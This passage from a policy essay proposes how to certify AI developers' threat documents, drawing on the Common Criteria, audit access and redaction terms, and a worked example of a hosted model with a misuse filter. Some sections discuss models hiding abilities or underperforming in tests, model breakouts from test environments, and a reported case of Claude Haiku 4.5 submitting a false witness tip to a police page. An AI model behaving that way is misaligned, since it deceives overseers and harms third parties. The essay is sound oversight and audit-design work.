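Some contributors have a stake in the proposal because they work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI companies or might want to. Being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. The contributors acknowledge that half the scale describes audits nobody can yet perform.

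By the table's descriptions, the lightweight review by Jurkovic and colleagues cannot rank above AAL-1, because all its information came from the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is closer to AAL-2. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies, not individual products, and plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

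### Access, redaction and publication

Each developer negotiates its own terms with assessors, and the terms changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fuller study behind its review of the automated-research section. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

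| Engagement | What the assessor sees | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information | Decide which non-public information METR may disclose |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's study of AI research at Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
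| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Require some redactions, but not veto it |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The move from a veto to a right of redaction, which Boero (2026) emphasised in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, matters because a company with a veto can stop a bad review from being published. Anthropic redacted nothing in the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who changed no conclusions during the company's checks. But readers would never have learned of a review that the company had vetoed, so published reviews can't show how companies use a veto.

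Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's AI research, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still give its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

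This is more open than the Common Criteria in one respect, because Common Criteria public summaries don't list what is missing. But it is weaker in that nobody outside Anthropic except METR reads the hidden evidence, so no second outsider checks METR's work as a certification body would. A second reader would be useful because METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

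Assessors who see more secrets also become more attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public AI models and later probed METR's public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

A good assessor needs more than access. Expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic looks for expertise and independence, and thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR goes further by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to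 August 2026.

Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, works on different terms. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the firm even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. As in the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays its evaluator, but here no accreditation body or certifier supervises the result. Anthropic notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

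Critics doubt that even METR is independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is understaffed, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties and that it shares an office with some AI company employees. An accountant with similar connections to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

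METR published disagreements with Anthropic in May and November, which is evidence that it doesn't simply endorse what it reads. The point about authority is harder to answer. SE Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's new terms, which remove the veto but still depend on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and the regulator can penalise it for what they find, whereas Anthropic can decide whether to act on the disagreements METR publishes.

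## Designing a certificate for AI threat documents

Anyone certifying an AI developer's threat document faces most of the choices that the governments behind the Common Criteria faced in the 1990s. They must decide who lists the threats, what the developer may assume, who pays and how long the certificate lasts.

### A threat document for a hosted model

In this invented example, a developer sells access to a language model over the internet. The model is good at programming, and the developer worries that criminals will use it to break into the networks of small firms, which rarely employ anyone to defend them. A separate program, the misuse filter, reads every request and answer and blocks help with break-ins. The developer writes five entries:

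- **Threat, T.NOVICE.** A person with no training in computer security uses the model to break into a small firm's network and steals or locks its files. This person has an ordinary computer, a paid account and a few weeks to spare, and wants money.
- **Policy, P.RECORDS.** The developer must keep a record of every blocked request for 90 days, because a regulator demands it.
- **Assumption, A.SECRET_WEIGHTS.** Nobody outside the company obtains the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.
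- **Assumption, A.FILTER_ON.** The misuse filter is running whenever anyone uses the model.
- **Assumption, A.OPEN_TESTS.** The model does not hide abilities when the developer tests it.

The threat has the three parts an evaluator looks for. The agent is the untrained criminal, the asset is the firm's files, and the adverse action is breaking in and taking or locking them. The policy does not stop the criminal, but the records might deter one, and deterrence counts as diminishing a threat under CCRA.

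Criminals broke into small firms before language models existed, so the developer cannot promise that T.NOVICE will never succeed. It can only claim that the model adds little to what such a person could already do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) mention a suitable test in *Declare and Justify*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This test, the "human uplift" study, measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Suppose 80 untrained volunteers attack a practice network, 40 with the model and 40 with only a search engine. If ten succeed with the model and two without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 such studies. The certifier would have to set the acceptable gap before the study, because the standard does not specify how far a control must diminish a threat.

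### Applying the rule on assumptions

The Common Criteria rule that assumptions may concern only the operational environment treats the developer's three assumptions differently:

| Assumption | Under the Common Criteria rule | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| A.SECRET_WEIGHTS | Allowed, and nobody tests it | A thief can run a copy with no filter |
| A.FILTER_ON | Allowed if the filter is outside the evaluated product; otherwise the laboratory must test the filter | Any customer can get help with a break-in |
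| A.OPEN_TESTS | Not allowed, because it concerns the product's behaviour | The ability tests show too little |

The developer would have to delete A.OPEN_TESTS and instead claim that its tests reveal what the model can do, and the laboratory would check that claim. This is a good result because every statement about the model's abilities depends on those tests. Developers do not always mention this themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0% for evidence that those processes were sufficient. The graders suggested that the developer state how far it assumes that its models do not underperform on purpose.

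Evaluators accept A.SECRET_WEIGHTS without testing it because it concerns the company's servers, staff and premises. But if a skilled thief copied the weights and posted them online, the untrained criminal could download the model and run it without the filter. The developer's defence against a weak attacker would therefore depend on its untested ability to keep out the strongest ones.

A.FILTER_ON depends on where the evaluation boundary is drawn. A developer that wanted an easy evaluation would submit only the model and leave the filter in the environment, much as a firewall vendor can leave its log server there.

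The rule exists partly because a laboratory cannot inspect every customer's premises. That reason does not apply to a model that customers use over the internet, because the vendor operates the only deployment, as Patel points out about online services in general. An AI certifier should therefore leave an assumption untested only if it concerns something the developer does not control. All three of these assumptions would need testing. The certifier could leave untested an assumption that small firms install security updates within a month, but reviewers should still ask whether it is realistic.

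### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart would make developers publish and justify all the assumptions behind their safety tests, unless publication would help criminals. Outside experts would review the justifications, and regulators could halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well, so the rule could stop a lot of work. A certifier could take the milder step of refusing the certificate or limiting it to the threats for which the justification holds.

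Testing for hidden abilities is easier when the threat is T.NOVICE than when it is a model acting on its own. Reviewers only need to get more out of the model than the criminal could, and they can have advantages the criminal lacks, such as a version without safety training that they may train further. If specialists with that access cannot make the model break into the practice network, an untrained customer probably cannot either. The method would fail if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them. To check the reviewers, a certifier could give them models trained to conceal a known ability and count how often they find it.

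The certifier could hire specialists to try to steal the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues note that a successful theft proves the defences are weak, but a failed attempt does not prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail too. The certificate should therefore describe the most capable attacker that the testers imitated.

The filter needs testing against persistence as well as skill. Frontier Model Forum advises that tests of widely available models consider what unsophisticated users can achieve by trying repeatedly. Suppose the filter blocks 99% of forbidden requests and each attempt is independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is

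1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the developer suspends an account after five blocked requests, the chance per account falls to about 5%. But if a criminal can open 20 accounts, the chance returns to 63%, so suspension helps little unless new accounts are hard to get. Real users also learn from each refusal, which makes the true chance higher. However, a break-in usually needs many useful answers, so one success is seldom enough.

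A good filter helps only when it is switched on. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". The assumption A.FILTER_ON might therefore hold for customers but not for the company's own staff, so the developer should have to say which users it covers.

A certifier can monitor the filter by sending forbidden requests at random times from accounts that the developer cannot recognise. If the filter were off for one hour a day, ten such requests a day would have about a 95% chance of revealing it within a week. The certifier would be breaking the developer's terms of use, so it would need legal protection.

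The developer could do this monitoring itself at less cost, but its management could put pressure on the staff who do it. According to Brundage and colleagues, US regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Developers should keep their own monitoring, but a certifier should not rely on it alone.

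### Who writes the threat list

The developer knows its model best and may notice a new ability months before anyone outside, but it also benefits from a short list of threats, as Common Criteria vendors do. A government has no model to sell, but it may need the products, and the NSA's profile for operating systems assumed conditions that few offices met.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have talked about creating an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

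The smart-card chip profile suggests how an industry list might turn out. Chipmakers paid for strict requirements because banks and passport offices were unlikely to buy a weak chip. AI developers would probably be strict about theft of the weights because the weights are their most valuable property. They might be lenient about T.NOVICE because they lose much less when a criminal breaks into a stranger's network.

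A public body should therefore write a minimum list, and developers should have to add threats specific to their models. This resembles strict conformance, under which a vendor may add threats but not drop any. Exact conformance would make the documents easier to compare, but a developer could not list a danger that the public body had missed. With so few developers at the frontier, allowing such additions matters more than comparability.

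People will argue about the body's membership whatever the rules. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to risks from AI. Experts from the companies have more obvious conflicts of interest. The body could publish its members' affiliations and include groups that speak for the likely victims, such as small-business associations and the police.

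### Judging whether the list is complete

There is a case for checking AI threat documents for missing threats, which Common Criteria evaluators need not do. The check would be subjective and take up reviewers' time, but a threat document is of little use if it omits the attack that happens, and METR's objection to Anthropic's report on automated research shows that outsiders can find a missing route to harm.

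Reviewers should therefore judge completeness, though only in the sense of whether the list suits this type of model and what people are known to do with such models. They could work in four steps:

1. Two teams write their own lists before they see the developer's. They use police reports, records of misuse, near misses and other developers' documents.
2. The certifier compares the three lists.
3. The developer adds each missing threat or explains why it does not apply.
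4. The certifier publishes the differences and the answers, and sends anything that would help criminals to the government instead.

Disagreement between the teams is useful because it gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 ways in which the model could help an intruder, the other lists 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 26. The first team found 12 of the second team's 18, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the ways that exist, there are about 30, and both teams missed about four. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

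The estimate is too low if the teams think alike. If they had read the same reports and shared 16 entries, the same calculation would give a total of 22.5, and the 22 entries found would look almost complete. The teams should therefore have different backgrounds. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), a study of how AI practitioners handle assumptions, found that what people questioned depended on their training and role. Technical staff often stopped asking questions once they saw a figure such as "40% higher". An ethicist in the study observed that doing well on a law-school admission test does not show that a model can solve legal problems.

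Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long used structured methods to look for hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how their experience with such critical systems could support AI developers' safety frameworks. These methods would help developers search for hazards systematically, but they work best on systems with specified parts and functions.

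### Who pays and who chooses the reviewer

Developers have the money to pay for reviews, but the Common Criteria record is mostly evidence against letting them choose the reviewer too. The conflict of interest is worse if they also pay the reviewer for other work. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. They suggest that payment could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy or business customers in high-risk sectors, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how they work.

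Insurers have good reason to want accurate reviews, but their position depends on whom they insure. A small firm's insurer pays for the break-in but usually cannot tell whether the criminal used a model, or whose model it was. The developer's insurer pays only if a court holds the developer liable. Business customers are in no better position, because T.NOVICE does not harm them.

The best response to this threat is a levy on developers, with the certifier assigning the reviewers. A company may, however, share less with reviewers it did not choose. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, which would discourage secrecy.

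Somebody must also supervise the reviewers. Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece on the White House accord about AI assessments. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit overseer that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. That power matters only if the overseer uses it, and critics of the Common Criteria scheme knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence.

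### Which model the certificate covers, and for how long

The certifier should name the model version, the filter version and each means of access (public, business and internal) that the certificate covers. Certifying only the weights would be precise, but customers use a service that also includes the filter, the account rules and any tools that let the model act. A certificate for the whole company would cover more, but it would be unclear exactly what the reviewers had examined. CCRA already prefers a similar breakdown for physically distributed products, with threats and assumptions discussed separately for each part of the environment.

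A certificate that names a model version also needs a way to check that the company runs that version. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that switched to a weaker model when their systems were overloaded and did not tell the evaluators. They expect auditors at the second of their four assurance levels to develop statistical signatures of the model's output and use them to confirm that customers get the version the auditors examined.

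The certifier also has to decide which changes need a new review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating evaluation as continuous improvement instead of a series of inspections after something goes wrong. But the organisations that specialise in testing frontier models have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, by the estimate of Brundage and colleagues, so they cannot examine every change in depth. For the example, the rules could look like this:

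| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Repeat the ability tests before release |
| New tool or means of access | Repeat the tests for that tool or means of access |
| Stricter filter | Notify the certifier, and check automatically that the filter still blocks what it blocked before |
| Published way round the filter | Suspend the certificate unless the developer fixes the filter within days |
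| Break-in traced to the model | Compare the method with the threat list |
| Theft of the weights | End the certificate for T.NOVICE |
| One year since the last full review | Review the company's security and the whole threat list |

A developer who makes a filter stricter only has to give notice, because developers should not have to delay a repair, as they sometimes have to when a fix counts as a major change under the EUCC. A published way around the filter is urgent because an untrained customer can copy it in minutes, much as a cheap clip would let anyone who found the USB drive carry out the attack on it.

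"Retrained" is hard to define. Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on how large a change in ability should require recertification. A rule based only on computing power would also miss gains from better data and training methods, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to track.

### How much documentation to demand

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that auditing an AI developer would cost $300,000–600,000 at their first assurance level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the two highest. If a developer released six models a year, auditing each at the second level would cost at least $6 million, and each audit would take months, so the next model might be released before it finished. Auditing the company once a year at that level and reviewing each model for $300,000 would cost about $2.8 million a year, or 0.6% of annual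 revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in California's law.

Small developers could not easily pay this, which is a reason to exempt those whose models are well behind the frontier. For the rest, reviewers' time is scarcer than money, so the certifier should ask for a document only if its contents could change the verdict. The test records, the log of changes to the filter, the reports of misuse and the reasons for leaving out a threat could all change it. A long description of the filter's design could do so only if reviewers compare it with the running system because, according to Frontier Model Forum, documentation shows the intended design and may not match what operates.

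Reviewers who see only the documents that seem relevant may miss a problem that nobody expected, and a developer could use a short list of documents to keep reviewers away from awkward subjects. Giving reviewers the right to request any further record would be better than requiring every developer to write everything down in advance.

### Where the comparison breaks

The Common Criteria assume that the product stands between the attacker and the asset, but an AI model can be the attacker. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a false tip from a supposed witness, which a spam filter stopped before it reached investigators. The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but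 did not explicitly prohibit filling in forms. No criminal was involved, so a document that listed only people as threat agents would have missed the case.

O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, argues that recent "breakouts" of AI models from their test environments reveal flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. If so, a certifier could prevent many of them by checking the developer's assumptions about its test environment. That check would not be enough for a model that looked for its own way around a restriction. Barnett and Thiergart warn that such a system might notice routes to harm that people miss, which makes it much harder to justify calling the threat list complete.

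Reviewers also have to discover what a model can do, because nobody specified it in advance, and Patel finds it unclear what to write in a requirement for a learned component. A model's failure to show a dangerous ability in tests proves little, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

The harm from T.NOVICE falls on firms that may never have heard of the developer. A buyer who dislikes a product's assumptions can choose another product, but a small firm that never bought the model cannot decline the risk. The developer's customers may prefer a weaker filter because it refuses fewer legitimate requests, so a regulator, not the market, would have to require the certificate.

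Common Criteria laboratories can search two decades of published attacks and flaws, but nobody has built a comparable catalogue for AI models. The gap is smaller for T.NOVICE than for a model that escapes its developer's control, because security specialists know well how criminals break into small firms. They don't yet know which steps a model makes easier. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so part of any catalogue would soon be out of date.

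### Whether an imperfect certificate is better than none

Supporters of certification point out that the public now depends on companies to disclose their own problems. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that required independent verification would end that dependence. It would also let insurers cover frontier AI by giving them a trusted basis for estimating catastrophic risks, which they currently lack. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that audits may lead companies to strengthen their internal controls, and that an auditor can examine secrets that a company cannot safely publish. It also cites a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do and that an outsider could catch.

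Common Criteria evaluations give this side some support, because they prompt fixes that benefit even customers who never read the certificate. A developer that had to defend A.OPEN_TESTS to reviewers would probably improve its tests, whatever the final verdict.

Critics worry about how people will use an evaluation's verdict. Barnett and Thiergart think developers who cannot justify the assumptions behind their safety tests should still run them, but should not use the results to argue that a model is safe, because that would create a false sense of security.

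The best evidence for their worry comes from criminal justice. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied a US standard for validating software that analyses mixed DNA samples. It examined five public reports by forensic laboratories and found that all could count as compliant. Yet the standard's writers had wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use wherever tests showed that it failed, and none of the five did so. Verbs such as "address" and "consider" let a laboratory comply with little or no testing. In at least one federal case, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

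Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is, and these laboratories were checking software they wanted to use, so outside reviewers might have been stricter. However, Jin and colleagues also mention two cases in which courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratories had set in their own studies. Judges could use a validation properly when it came with explicit limits, but were more easily misled when they had only the word "compliant".

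Both sides could therefore accept a certificate that consists mostly of limits. For the example, it might read:

- **Examined:** one model version and one filter version, for public and business customers. The reviewers did not examine internal use.
- **Result:** three of 40 untrained volunteers broke into the practice network with the model, and two of 40 without it. A study of this size would probably miss a doubling of the success rate.
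- **Hidden abilities:** the reviewers found none. In a trial, the same methods revealed seven of ten abilities that the certifier had deliberately concealed in other models.
- **Threat list:** two teams found 26 ways in which the model could help an intruder, and probably missed at least four.
- **Weights:** hired specialists failed to steal them in six weeks. Nobody tested the defences against a foreign intelligence service.

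A developer's sales staff would be reluctant to quote this wording, and some readers would still shorten it to "certified". Patel has the same doubt about adding detail to Common Criteria certificates, since he does not know whether buyers would read it. A regulator could partly solve this by prohibiting developers from advertising the certificate without stating its limits.
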